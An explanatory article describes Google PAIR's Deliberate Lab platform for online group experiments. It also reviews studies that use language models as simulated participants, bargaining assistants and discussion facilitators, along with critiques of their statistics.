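# Deliberate Lab: Google PAIR's platform for group experiments with people and language models

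## How Deliberate Lab runs a live group experiment

Deliberate Lab is free, open-source software for running online experiments on groups of people who take part at the same time. It comes from People + AI Research (PAIR), a Google team now part of Google DeepMind. Researchers can set up most experiments without programming. Participants open a link in a web browser and chat, answer surveys, hold elections, bargain or divide up money, while a researcher follows them on a dashboard. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as Gemini, GPT and Claude, can join as group members or moderate the conversation.

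Social scientists have long studied groups by having people play games together in a room. Doing this online is difficult, mainly because of the tools. Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deliberate Lab*, the paper that presents the platform, that survey products such as Qualtrics and Gorilla have each person take part alone, at any time. z-Tree, oTree and Empirica handle several people at once, and experimental economists rely on the first two, but the experimenter has to program each study, and their designers did not have LLM participants in mind. Newer research systems usually let only one person talk to a group of LLMs. In an interview with Bhatia (2026), *How Google DeepMind is advancing multi-party AI research with Deliberate Lab*, the paper's joint first author, Crystal Qian, said her team contacted researchers who had run well-known group studies with AI and found that each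 had built custom software and hosted their own models, which made the work hard for others to repeat.

PAIR's public code repository dates from 6 February 2024, according to *Deliberate Lab*, its entry in the open-source catalogue Ecosyste.ms. The code carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and a notice that it is "not an official Google product". The team opened a hosted copy to outside researchers in October 2024, added LLM participants as an alpha feature in March 2025, and released the paper in October 2025. Deliberation Lab, a separate system from the University of Pennsylvania, runs fully automated discussion experiments by text, audio or video.

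### One study from start to finish

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a moderated chat changes people's minds about closing a town's main street to cars. She wants groups of four, each with two supporters and two opponents. She recruits twelve people through Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for online studies.

She builds the study out of stages, which are the steps of an experiment. The platform offers about 18 ready-made ones. Hers run in this order: terms of service, an information page, a profile, a survey with the yes-or-no question about the street, a transfer stage, a ten-minute group chat, the same survey again, a reveal that shows the group how its members answered, and a payout. She could also have started from a template or copied a colleague's study. She can rearrange the stages until the first participant joins, but the design is fixed after that,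 so it helps to run a trial first.

The twelve recruits click the link, without logging in, and enter what users call a lobby. The lobby is itself a cohort, the platform's word for a set of participants who go through an experiment together and share its group data. Here they read the instructions, receive pseudonyms such as Anonymous Owl (visible names and genders can sway a group) and answer the survey. Then they wait at the transfer stage. The software tracks who still has the page open, and as soon as two connected supporters and two connected opponents are waiting, it creates a new cohort and moves the four into it. Deliberate Lab's *Changelog* dates this automatic matching to June 2025. An experimenter can also move people by hand, but each person then has to click to accept the transfer, according to Deliberate Lab's *Run experiment cohorts*.

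Seven of the twelve support the closure and five oppose it. Two groups fill up, leaving three supporters and one opponent in the lobby, who can't form a group under the matching rule. Experimenters usually pair a transfer stage with a timeout that removes unmatched people after a set period, but for now she keeps the four as reserves.

In the two full groups, a setting keeps the chat closed until everyone has arrived, and a countdown ends the chat. PAIR added timers after the early pilots, in which participants wanted to talk for longer than the schedule allowed. Four minutes into the chat, a supporter in the second group goes quiet, and the dashboard marks him as inactive. The researcher opens a live view of his screen and sends an attention check, which he must answer to show that he is still there. He doesn't answer, so she presses the "boot" button to remove him and transfers one of the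 waiting supporters into his place.

She goes to this trouble because she is measuring groups rather than individuals. When someone abandons an ordinary survey, the researcher loses one row of data. When someone leaves a four-person discussion, the other three have already read that person's arguments and perhaps shifted because of them, a two-against-two split is no longer balanced, and any vote or payout that depended on four people can't be compared with those in other groups. If each participant has a 5% chance of dropping out, independently of the rest, a group of four stays whole with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so nearly one group in five is damaged. At 10%, about a third are. Bhatia, writing on behalf of Prolific, points out that an inattentive or dishonest participant does the same harm as an absent one. Prolific has an obvious interest in selling reliable recruits, but the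 arithmetic is the same whoever does it.

A replacement brings the group back to full size, but the newcomer has missed four minutes of the conversation. The experimenter will have to decide whether to keep that group's data, preferably by a rule she wrote down beforehand.

The groups finish, see the reveal stage and reach the payout, where she can tie rewards to completing stages, to quiz answers or to chance. The platform then sends each person back to Prolific. Deliberate Lab's *Set up Prolific integration* describes separate return codes for people who finished, failed an attention check or were removed by the experimenter, so that Prolific can treat them differently. The three recruits still in the lobby time out, which leaves her with two groups of four from the original twelve recruits. One of those groups was patched. She downloads one archive with the study's configuration, the chat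 transcripts, the survey answers and a spreadsheet of bonuses to pay.

An experimenter can watch a dozen people herself but not hundreds, so Deliberate Lab has a help button that alerts her and a search box that finds a participant by pseudonym or Prolific number. She still has to judge whom to nudge, whom to remove and when to give up on a group. Pennsylvania's Deliberation Lab instead matches participants and runs sessions without live staff, using written files that another team can run again exactly. Its developers argue that results are hard to compare when procedures and habits differ between laboratories. Deliberation Lab's *Tools* shows that the system is built on Empirica and a commercial video service. It needs more hands-on configuration than Deliberate Lab. Deliberate Lab is easier to start with and better for rescuing a session that is going wrong, but two experimenters with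 the same design might rescue different groups.

### How a language model joins the conversation

An LLM can join a study as a mediator or as an agent participant. A mediator is attached to a chat stage and can only read and write messages there. An agent participant goes through the stages as a person would, chatting and filling in surveys and rankings. In both cases, the experimenter supplies an access key for the model and pays its provider. The menus list Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models. Experimenters can use many others through gateway services, and a volunteer contributed a connector for models that researchers host themselves.

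The street study might have a mediator with instructions to keep the discussion civil and draw out quiet members. When Anonymous Owl writes that the shops will lose half their trade, the message's arrival in the database triggers a call to the model. The software builds the prompt from the mediator's name and persona, the experimenter's instructions, whatever she has chosen to include from earlier stages (such as the survey answers), and the chat transcript so far, with a speaker and a time for each line.

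The transcript includes times because the first agents lost track of the order of a conversation and would answer old remarks while ignoring the latest one. PAIR reformatted the transcript and added an instruction to reason through the dialogue in order.

The model returns a structured response with named fields, normally for the message, whether to send it, and an explanation. If the `shouldRespond` field is false, nothing appears in the chat. This option also addresses an earlier problem. The first agents replied to nearly every message, which Qian and colleagues found made their interventions less effective. Experimenters can add their own fields. For example, a mediator that watches for abuse might score each message from 1 to 5 for severity and reply only above some threshold. The method is simple and cheap, but the same model writes the reply and judges whether it is worth sending.

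At first, when several agents had a reply ready, the software picked one at random and logged the others, a method the team called hand-raising. This stopped working well with faster models, which answered before any person could finish a sentence and took over the conversation. PAIR then added a words-per-minute setting that makes an agent wait as if it were typing. At 120 words a minute, a 60-word reply appears about 30 seconds after the model produces it.

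Deliberate Lab's *Agent design* describes how agent participants post messages. The model first generates a reply, which the software holds for a typing delay. The software then checks a log to see whether a different agent has already answered the message that triggered the call. If one has, the late reply never appears. *Agent design* gives no exact formula for the delay, specifying only that it depends on the words-per-minute setting, but the natural reading is that the reply's length is divided by that speed. If so, and ignoring the time the models take to generate text, a 60-word reply would take 30 seconds to post at 120 words a minute and 15 seconds at 240, so the faster agent would shut out the slower one. A 20-word reply at 120 words a minute would take only 10 seconds and beat them both. The speed setting is meant to control how often an agent speaks, but brevity would affect this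 too. Someone comparing a terse persona with a long-winded one could therefore easily mistake a difference in airtime for a difference in persuasiveness.

The check also looks only for other agents. Four people can write a lot in thirty seconds, and the waiting reply won't reflect any of it.

Early on, an agent with the pseudonym Anonymous Bear was liable to make bear puns and add emojis. The default prompt now tells the model to disregard the name's meaning, and Deliberate Lab's *Add LLM agent participants to experiment* describes reminding each agent participant that it is a human, not the animal. The developers say they cannot rule out subtler effects from the names. The platform also offers numbered pseudonyms, such as Anonymous 5192, which seem safer for studies that compare people with models.

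Agent participants finish surveys much faster than people do, so they can enter an empty chat and move on unless the experimenter makes everyone wait for the group to arrive. They do not see linked videos, and the platform does not yet support them in comprehension checks, role assignment, reveals or payouts. The developers recommend doing a trial run before every launch. They also recommend checking the logged prompts even when the agents seem to be working properly, because a model can give a plausible answer without having seen the information that the design assumes it has.

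### Use in the first year

In the twelve months after the hosted version opened, people from about two dozen organisations registered 88 experimenter accounts. They created 597 experiments, with 9,195 participant entries across 2,113 cohorts. Participants passed 395 (75%) of the 527 attention checks that experimenters sent, and experimenters removed 393 people.

These numbers are respectable for a small research project, but the count of experiments overstates how much the platform was used. PAIR deletes experiment data after six months to comply with European privacy law, so details survive only for the 222 experiments that 38 experimenters created in the most recent half-year. Nobody joined 74% of those, which leaves 57 with any participants. Qian and colleagues think most of the empty ones were internal trials in which someone was still adjusting the design, which is plausible. Most experiments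 over the year were pilots with fewer than 100 people, and a few large studies account for the peaks in participation. The figure of 9,195 counts entries, so it may include the same person more than once. The figures also understate use in some ways, because some accounts belonged to whole teams and at least two institutions run private copies that aren't counted.

LLMs featured in 39% of the 222 experiments, more often as mediators than as participants. That figure includes trials without participants, and the published data do not show how many of the 57 experiments with participants used an LLM. Some users said they came only for the multi-user chat. The paper presents two large studies as examples. A leader election among 1,000 people used no AI, while a bargaining game with 300 people gave each player a private AI assistant.

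The paper also reports interviews with five experimenters, who were each paid about $45. All five rated the platform's usefulness at 4 or 5 out of 5, but their ratings for ease of use were 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1. The 5 came from a psychology student with little coding experience, who estimated that building the election study elsewhere would have taken at least two or three months. The 2 and the 1 came from the two engineers, the strongest programmers of the five, though the one who gave a 1 still put the chance of recommending the platform at 10 out of 10. The engineers may have rated it lower because a no-code tool frustrates people who can code, or because they knew the platform less well than the student did, and five interviews are too few to separate the two explanations. The interviewees were also existing users talking to the people who made the software, so their praise needs some discounting.

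One user found the order of steps for setting up a task confusing, and others called the interface clunky. The no-code tools did not cover everything the bargaining game needed, so the economics student who ran it had to program a new stage. An AI safety researcher planning one-to-one debates between people and models thought ordinary survey software would be enough for the time being.

### Limits, and what has changed since

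When the paper appeared in October 2025, participants could communicate only by text. Users had asked for audio and video, which would raise questions about how to disguise an agent's voice and who speaks when. The changelog, whose latest entry is from 21 October 2025, lists support for YouTube clips on information pages but not for spoken conversation. Pennsylvania's system is a better choice for researchers who need to hear or see people talk.

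Agents also used to answer messages but never open a conversation. The October update lets an experimenter write an agent's opening line in advance, and agent participants can now start the discussion if they find the chat empty. The script in Deliberate Lab's *Create a Demo Experiment via API*, a tutorial on building studies in Python, has one setting that lets an agent's own messages trigger further calls and another that keeps the agent silent until people have posted a minimum number of messages. But a new message still has to trigger each call, so nothing prompts the mediator to speak when a discussion dries up, which is when a human moderator would step in.

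Interviewees had two common requests for the no-code editor. The first was a way to run many versions of a study that differ in some detail, such as reward size or the wording of an instruction. Deliberate Lab's *Variables* describes an alpha feature that does much of this. The experimenter lists the possible values, and the software draws from them at random, once for the whole experiment, once per cohort or once per participant. The documentation is inconsistent about whether the feature works with LLM agents (an opening note rules it out, but a later passage explains how variables fill in agents' prompts), so anyone who needs both should test the combination first. The second request was conditional branching, in which a participant's answers determine which stages come next. The changelog doesn't list this, and the variables feature doesn't provide it. The closest available feature matches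 people into cohorts by their survey answers, which changes whom they meet but not which stages they go through.

Researchers can quickly copy a design using shareable study files, but if the design depends on a commercial model, they also need access to that model to replicate the study. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that reliance on proprietary services may limit who can repeat a study.

The last problem, which now affects any online study of human conversation, is that participants paste in text that an LLM wrote for them. This corrupts the deliberation being studied, and in a study that compares people with models, it blurs the two groups. The October update added a setting that disables pasting in the chat, which will stop participants unless they are willing to retype an answer from another window.

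## Language models as stand-ins for human participants

In two studies, researchers ran human groups on Deliberate Lab and then gave LLM agents the same starting conditions. One study is about bargaining and the other, *To Mask or to Mirror* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025), is about leader elections. Payments to the 748 people in the election study, a half-hour group experiment, came to about £7,500. Replacing every participant with an LLM, once for each of three companies' models, cost about $250. That difference shows why social scientists would like to know whether a model can take a participant's place.

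### Electing a leader at sea

Lost at Sea is a psychology exercise from the 1970s. Players imagine they are adrift on a raft and judge which salvaged items would best help them survive. Survival experts supplied the right answers, so every player gets a score. In earlier face-to-face studies, groups tended to put men in charge even though women scored just as well.

The online version enrolled 824 people from Britain and the United States, a number some accounts round up to 1,000. The analysis covers the 748 whose groups stayed complete. They formed 187 groups of four, each with two people who used he/him pronouns and two who didn't. Members of 88 groups chose their own names, avatars and pronouns, while members of the other 99 appeared as animals such as Bear or Cat.

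Each person picked the more useful item from five pairs (water or a floating cushion, for example) and then discussed such choices in a group chat. Everyone rated from 0 to 10 how much they wanted to lead, and the two with the highest ratings became the candidates. Members then ranked one another. Under Condorcet's rule, the candidate whom more voters prefer head to head wins. A Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, settled ties. Ties could easily happen because nobody could rank themselves, so only two of the four ballots ranked both candidates.

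The leader answered five new pairs, and the group's bonus depended partly on the result. The other three members answered the same pairs privately, which showed who should have been elected. The optimal leader gap is the best member's score minus the elected leader's.

Suppose Ana gets all five pairs right, Ben four, Cleo three and Dan two. Ana rates her wish to lead at 4, while Ben rates his at 8 and Dan at 9, so she doesn't reach the ballot. Ben wins, and the gap between his score and Ana's is one point out of five, or 20%. This counts as self-exclusion because the best member didn't stand. If Ana had stood against Ben and lost, the same 20% would count as peer-exclusion. The label "self-exclusion" is slightly misleading, since two eager rivals can keep a fairly willing person off the ballot.

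Men and non-men scored almost the same in the identified groups, 3.21 and 3.14 out of five. But men rated their wish to lead at 6.7 on average, compared with 5.5 for non-men, and won 57 of the 88 elections (65%). The gender gap averaged 14.5%, with 5.0 points from self-exclusion and 9.5 from peer-exclusion. Under pseudonyms, men won 54 of 99 elections (55%) and the gap fell to 10.7%. Peer-exclusion fell to 4.2 points, while self-exclusion rose to 6.5, since men still volunteered more readily.

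Qian and colleagues conclude that hiding identities makes the vote fairer but doesn't remove the reluctance to stand. That is plausible, though the evidence on who wins is weaker than it looks. A 65% share differs clearly from an even split and a 55% share doesn't, but chance alone would produce a difference that large between the two shares about one time in six (p ≈ 0.16).

### The same elections with models voting

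The researchers then built an agent for each person, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all small models available in April 2025. Each prompt gave the person's age, sex, ethnicity and job status, along with survey answers about leadership, risk and whether men or women lead better. One agent played a 66-year-old British man with no survival experience who rated his appetite for risk 7 out of 10. The agents answered the item pairs, rated their wish to lead and voted. Instead of talking to each other, they read the matching human group's chat, because model-written conversations in early trials went in directions that human ones never did.

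*The gender bias that won't die* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that, with identities visible, Gemini's agents elected the same person as the human group 46.6% of the time. A random pick would match 25% of the time. Picking randomly between the two men would match about 32%, given how often men won, so Gemini's agents were responding to more than gender. Their optimal leader gap was 10.7%, and, as with people, most of it came from peer-exclusion. GPT's agents also matched human choices more often than chance, and their gap was 8.0%. Claude's agents did not match more often than chance, but their gap was only 2.0%. Qian and colleagues therefore describe Gemini and GPT as mirrors of human behaviour, and Claude as a mask, because it covers human bias and chooses on merit.

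The claim about Claude is hard to accept as it stands. The researchers used the agents' own scores to calculate how far each model's leaders trailed the best member of their group, and Claude's agents nearly all scored the same. Their standard deviation was about 0.4 points, compared with about 0.9 for people, and in 82 of the 88 groups at least one agent playing a man tied for best with one playing a non-man. When most of the group ties for first place, almost any leader is optimal. If Claude's scores were all twos and threes, which roughly fits the published averages, a leader picked at random would trail the best member by about 3% of the five-point scale. Among the human participants, a random pick would trail by nearly 20%. Claude's gap of 2.0% and the human gap of 14.5% are therefore both modest improvements on chance.

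Claude's agents also averaged only 2.84 correct answers on the survival questions, compared with about 3.2 for people, so a human group would probably have earned less by handing them the task. They elected men more often than GPT's agents did, in 57% of identified elections compared with 50%.

Under pseudonyms, an agent still knew the gender of the person it was playing but not that of the others. Gemini and GPT now matched human choices better than chance only where people had elected a man. Claude's agents elected men in 73% of groups, and their gap rose to 4.2%. Qian and colleagues suspect that Claude corrects for bias when it can see gender and otherwise relies on signals such as confident writing. But much of the change came before anyone voted. Claude's agents volunteered more when playing men and less when playing women, so all-male ballots rose from 11 in 88 groups to 25 in 99. This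 suggests that how Claude played its own part mattered at least as much as how it judged the others. Bhatia writes that all three models became more gender-biased under pseudonyms, but Gemini's share of male leaders fell from 61% to 58%.

In a final version, the researchers removed the personal details and gave the agents only the chat. The gender difference in volunteering necessarily disappeared, and the agents' choices no longer matched the human ones. The match had therefore depended on the personal details, and the chat alone was not enough to produce it. The researchers also found that insisting less on the persona in the prompts lowered the match. They had revised the prompts about ten times on part of the same sample, so the published rates may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

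Personas can also add a bias that the participants didn't have. Gemma 3, an open model that the researchers tested separately, averaged 4.23 correct answers when playing identified men and 3.69 when playing the others. The difference disappeared without personas. Human participants showed no such difference, so the gap in Gemma's scores came from a stereotype in the model.

### Trading chips

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with no conversation. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. For each other colour, the software draws a private value for each player between $0.10 and $1.00. The players alternate over nine turns, each offering some chips of one colour for some of another. The other two accept or decline in private, and if both accept, the software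 picks one of them at random. A player's surplus is the rise in the value of their chips, and human players could collect it in cash. The study had 216 people, split equally between games with two, three and four colours.

Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to the seller and $0.90 to the buyer, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to both. If the seller trades 5 blue chips for 4 green, the seller gives up $1.00 and receives $2.00, a gain of $1.00. The buyer gives up $2.00 and receives $4.50, a gain of $2.50. Together they gain $3.50, which is five times the $0.70 difference in their values for a blue chip. At a price of 3 green chips, the seller would gain $0.50 and the buyer $3.00, so the price affects how they divide the $3.50 but not the total.

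To judge the totals, the researchers calculated the most a group could have gained if everyone's values had been public. They used a linear program to find the final holdings that maximise the sum of v(i,g) × a(i,g) over all players and colours, where v(i,g) is the value player i places on a chip of colour g and a(i,g) is the number of those chips player i ends up with. Chips can't be created or destroyed, and no player can hold a negative number of chips or end up poorer than they started. For the buyer and seller alone, the best outcome moves all ten blue chips and creates $7.00, so the trade above achieves 50% of the maximum gain. Players can't be expected to reach 100%, because they don't know one another's values.

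GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both versions from May 2024, started from the same hands as the people. Each played only against copies of itself, in a separate simulation program called EDSL. The researchers also wrote a Bayesian agent for this game alone. It assigns a probability to each set of values the others might hold, makes the offer with the highest expected gain, and discards any values that an acceptance or refusal rules out. These are the averages for the three-colour game, with the last two columns covering accepted offers only:

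| Players | Share of upper bound | Chips offered per chip requested | Proposer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | 1.04 | $1.21 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 1.77 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 1.39 | $0.33 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | 0.94 | $3.17 |

Only GPT-4o's results were close to those of people. The three-point difference between them is based on 48 games each and has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so they could still differ by a fair amount.

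People and GPT-4o reached their totals differently. People mostly proposed swapping about equal numbers of chips, which looks fair whatever the chips are worth. GPT-4o offered nearly two chips for each one it wanted and kept little of the gain. This generosity barely affects the group total because, as in the blue-chip trade, a low price moves money from seller to buyer without destroying any. But it would matter a lot to anyone using GPT-4o to bargain against a tougher opponent. GPT-4o also tended to commit its chips early and then have too few left for better trades later.

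Qian and colleagues suggest that training on cooperative dialogue made the models more willing to make concessions. Poor arithmetic may also have contributed. The models sometimes proposed trades that lost money, even though their prompt prohibited this. Human participants could see the calculated effect of each offer on their screen, while a model proposing a trade had to work it out from the values and holdings listed in its prompt.

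The Bayesian agents' 80% also may not carry over to games with people. The agents assume that others will accept any offer that leaves them better off, which was true in these games because the others were Bayesian agents too. People often reject a lopsided offer even when they would profit from it, and no group included both people and machines.

### Newer models, and groups that talk

Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, and the bargaining results changed quickly. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did worse than people when the researchers tried them, and about 90% of their offers were one-for-one swaps. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) then used more elaborate prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and groups of its agents reached 59.5% of the bound, against 53.7% for people. The 53.7% figure corresponds to the earlier four-colour game, so it isn't comparable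 with the 59% above. Different instructions took one model from below human level to above it, so it is risky to attribute a bargaining style to "LLMs" in general.

The missing conversation is a more serious limitation of the Lost at Sea comparison. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) compared discussions among groups of three LLM agents with 500 human group chats about a logic puzzle, in which players decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. For both agents and people, discussion often improved on the group's average starting score (in 64% of human groups) but much less often on its best member's (18%). However, the agents followed the majority more, raised fewer of the answers that only one member had started with, and stopped after roughly 5 to 13 turns, compared with 28 for people. The models were Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b, so these findings may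 not apply to larger ones. Still, they support the decision not to give the Lost at Sea agents model-written chat, and they suggest that a complete simulation of those elections would have matched the human results less closely than the partial one did.

Language models can also match people's average behaviour without varying as much as people do. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, had nine models replay a large experiment in which people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours on a network. They continued with Llama 4 because its average came closest to that of people. On a regular grid, its agents cooperated 29% of the time and people 37%, with a similar early decline. But the standard deviation between individuals was 0.07 for the agents and 0.17 for people. On an irregular network,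 the spread nearly matched, but the agents still reacted differently from people to their neighbours' moves. A model picked for convenience, rather than as the closest of nine, would probably match people less well.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) tabulates fifteen comparisons of LLMs and people in strategic games, all of which measured a difference between the two. *SimBench* (2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human behaviour and found that even the best model had limited ability to simulate groups.

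Part of the cause seems to be post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, measured how well models predict the recorded choices of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Assistant models did worse than the raw models they were built from, and the difference grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Alibaba's Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These effects are small, but the trend gives little reason to expect that the next release will make a better participant.

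Binz and colleagues also found that details about a person, such as age, gender and education, hardly improved predictions of that person's answers. This seems to conflict with Lost at Sea, where removing the personas eliminated the match. Both results can hold if a persona mainly conveys group tendencies. Knowing that men volunteer more helps predict which of four people will win an election, even if it reveals little about how a particular man would answer a question.

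The male-leaning defaults of 2025 may not have lasted either. In *BiasLab* (2026), ten newer models, including GPT-5.2, all leaned towards women when asked directly whether men or women make better managers. That question measures a stated opinion rather than a vote cast after reading a chat, so Lost at Sea would need to be rerun to show whether its gender results still apply.

### Copying people or outdoing them

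Forecasting which leaders real teams will elect requires a model that makes the same mistakes as the teams, while helping someone choose a leader requires one that avoids those mistakes. No model can fully do both in the same election, because one that matched every human choice in the identified groups would have the same 14.5% gap, and one that always picked the best member would disagree with people whenever they chose someone else.

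*Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) calls these roles sampler and solver, and tests whether skill in one brings skill in the other. Five agents negotiated a regulation over fifteen turns, with an authority ready to decide whatever they left open. Without structured notes, 314 of 315 runs ended without agreement, including those with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and turning on the models' private reasoning made no difference. When the agents kept a short ledger of concessions and open issues, most runs ended in agreement, and for some models nearly all did. Real negotiations of this type reach full consensus about a third of the time. Andric ran no human groups on the same scenarios, so the comparison is loose, but outcomes that are nearly all failures or nearly all successes don't resemble human results.

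The two roles also need different tests. Testing a solver requires a task with a right answer, which Lost at Sea has and most political or workplace decisions don't. Testing a sampler requires human data from the same task, including how widely individuals vary and what they respond to. Collecting that data removes much of the saving that makes simulated participants attractive. Three models given the same prompts behaved differently in Lost at Sea, and it took data from the 187 human groups to show which of them resembled people. For a new experiment with no human data, a researcher has no sound way to choose between them. Researchers can still use agents to find a confusing instruction or a broken stage before the paid participants arrive, and Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a model trained on records of human choices, predicted people better even in tasks it had not seen. But researchers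 still need human participants to estimate what people will do in a new group experiment.

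## Language models as assistants and facilitators in human groups

In two studies from 2026, researchers put a language model in live groups of people. In one, it advised players of the chip-trading game or traded for them. In the other, it moderated short discussions about donations to charity. In both studies, people preferred a different kind of help from the kind that improved results most.

### Advisor, Coach or Delegate

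Zhu and colleagues offered their trading agent, which had slightly outperformed human groups, to 243 people in 81 groups of three. Each group played three games and was offered a different kind of help in each, in random order. The Advisor recommends a move, which the player can accept, edit or ignore. The Coach comments on a move after the player drafts it. The Delegate makes the move itself, and the player can read its reasons but can't stop it. All three members were offered the same kind of help, could decline it on any turn, and couldn't see whether the others were using it.

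When participants were asked what they would choose for another game, 44% picked the Advisor, 19% the Delegate, 15% the Coach and 21% no AI. But groups did best with the Delegate, reaching about 62% of the theoretical maximum surplus, compared with 54% with the Advisor, 56% with the Coach and 54% without AI.

The evidence for the Delegate's gain is suggestive at best. The paper's abstract calls the gain significant, but the p-value rises from 0.033 to 0.10 after correction for testing three kinds of help. Zhu and colleagues also took the groups without AI from the earlier bargaining study instead of randomising people between AI and no AI. They matched the recruitment, pay and interface, but the two sets of players may have differed in other ways. The comparison between the Delegate and the Advisor is safer because the same groups used both in random order. The Delegate leads by almost 8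 points, a little over two standard errors on a rough calculation from the published spread of scores.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter", meaning that players often kept the model's proposals from being offered. The same model powered all three kinds of help, and accepted trades that began with its proposals created more joint surplus than trades people devised alone. But players asked the Advisor for help with only 55% of their offers, and when they did, they changed its recommendation 29% of the time, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it. Only 30.5% of Coach users revised an offer after its comments, and they kept their first decision 96% of the time when responding to other people's offers.

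This account fits the Coach better than the Advisor. Accepted AI-assisted offers were nearly as good in Advisor games as in Delegate games ($3.20 and $3.29 of joint surplus each) and about as common (158 and 160). The offers people made without help differed much more, at $2.68 in Advisor games and $3.11 in Delegate games, and more of them were accepted in Delegate games. They account for nearly nine-tenths of the difference in total surplus between the two. Editing by Advisor users can't explain why people who weren't using the AI traded better when a Delegate was available.

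The Delegate may have helped everyone by making better offers. Players who never used it for their own proposals earned 21.6% more than players in the earlier human-only games. Zhu and colleagues describe the Delegate as a "market-maker" and take the result as a sign that it did not exploit unassisted opponents. But the gain has a p-value of 0.054, or 0.16 after correction, and people chose whether to use the AI, so good bargainers may have preferred to play by hand. Zhu and colleagues raise this problem and point out that non-users saw no such benefit in Advisor games, which had just as many good AI offers.

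The timing also favoured the Delegate. The model took about 10.5 seconds of a 60-second turn to respond. Advisor and Coach users then had to read its answer and decide what to do, while the Delegate could act at once. The researchers deliberately didn't tell players how well the agent performed. Without that information, players had a sensible reason to want a veto, so their preference for the Advisor needn't be a mistake. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise: the agent's move would go ahead unless the player cancelled it within a short period.

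### Dividing $7,200 among nine charities

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied groups that the model could influence only through its messages. Groups of three decided how to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities, whose causes ranged from eye care in India to ocean plastic. In each of three rounds, each person privately split a budget among three of the charities, discussed it with the others for five minutes, and then privately split it again.

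Study 1, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, all with the same short prompt to help the group agree on an exact split. Study 2, with 675 people, used only Gemini and gave each group one round with a summarising facilitator, one with a principles-based facilitator, and one with none. The summariser recapped people's views and pointed out common ground. The principles-based facilitator looked for six problems, such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons, and responded with a question or a nudge. Both were instructed to stay neutral and not to introduce their own ideas. Across the two studies there were 846 different participants, some of whom took part twice.

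The researchers told participants that groups that agreed more would have more say over the real money. They averaged the three members' final splits to get each group's decision, then combined all the groups' decisions, weighting each by the group's consensus score.

The consensus score is based on Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement defined as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ. Dₒ is the average squared difference between two members' shares for the same charity. Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two of the group's nine shares, regardless of charity. The score is (300α + 100)/4, which rescales α from its possible range in this task, −1/3 to 1, to a range of 0 to 100.

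Suppose the members begin with (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Dₒ is 0.078 and Dₑ is 0.060, so α is −0.30 and the score is about 3. After the discussion they choose (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Dₒ falls to 0.0067 and Dₑ to 0.020, so α rises to 0.67 and the score to 75.

With three people and three charities, the formula simplifies to the percentage of the variation among the nine shares that comes from differences between the charities' averages. In the example, the averages start at 37%, 30% and 33%, so the group barely favours any charity and scores close to zero. Groups that like an even split can therefore score low even when their members nearly agree. If each member gives 34% to a different charity and 33% to the other two, their shares for any charity differ by at most one percentage point, yet the group scores 0 and has almost no say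 over the money. A group with a strong favourite can score above 90 even if its members differ by several points.

### Little effect on agreement

Discussion itself brought people much closer together, whether or not a facilitator was present. These are the averages for Study 2:

| Facilitator | Score before | Score after | "Felt heard" (1 to 5) | Human messages per discussion | Variance in messages per member |
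|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 80.7 | 4.5 | 15.0 | 2.22 |
| Summarising | 50.4 | 82.2 | 4.4 | 14.0 | 2.39 |
| Principles-based | 51.1 | 77.5 | 4.4 | 14.0 | 2.14 |

Scores rose by 31.8 points with the summariser, 28.9 without a facilitator and 26.4 with the principles-based facilitator. Parisi and colleagues found no significant difference between either facilitator and the unfacilitated rounds. They describe the effects of facilitation as consistently positive, but scores rose less with the principles-based facilitator than with none. Each comparison has a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the summariser could still have a modest benefit. Neither facilitator had a clear advantage on measures based on distance and standard deviation, so the null result doesn't depend on the score's treatment of even splits.

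Every group in Study 1 had a facilitator, so the study can't show whether facilitation helps. Scores rose by 27.9 points with Haiku, 26.2 with Gemini and 17.3 with GPT-5 mini, but participants preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini to Haiku. They also rated Haiku much lower for making the discussion productive (3.1 out of 5, against 4.1 and 4.2 for the other two). Haiku spoke twice per discussion on average. Gemini wrote about 540 words in five minutes, more than four times as many as the three people combined.

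The median unfacilitated discussion ended with a perfect score of 100, which the researchers acknowledge probably limited what a facilitator could add. The incentive made a perfect score more likely because it rewarded agreement, whatever the group agreed on. But some groups did need help, as a quarter of unfacilitated discussions ended at 72 or below. A quarter ended at 69 or below with the summariser and at 57 or below with the principles-based facilitator, so neither seems to have helped struggling groups.

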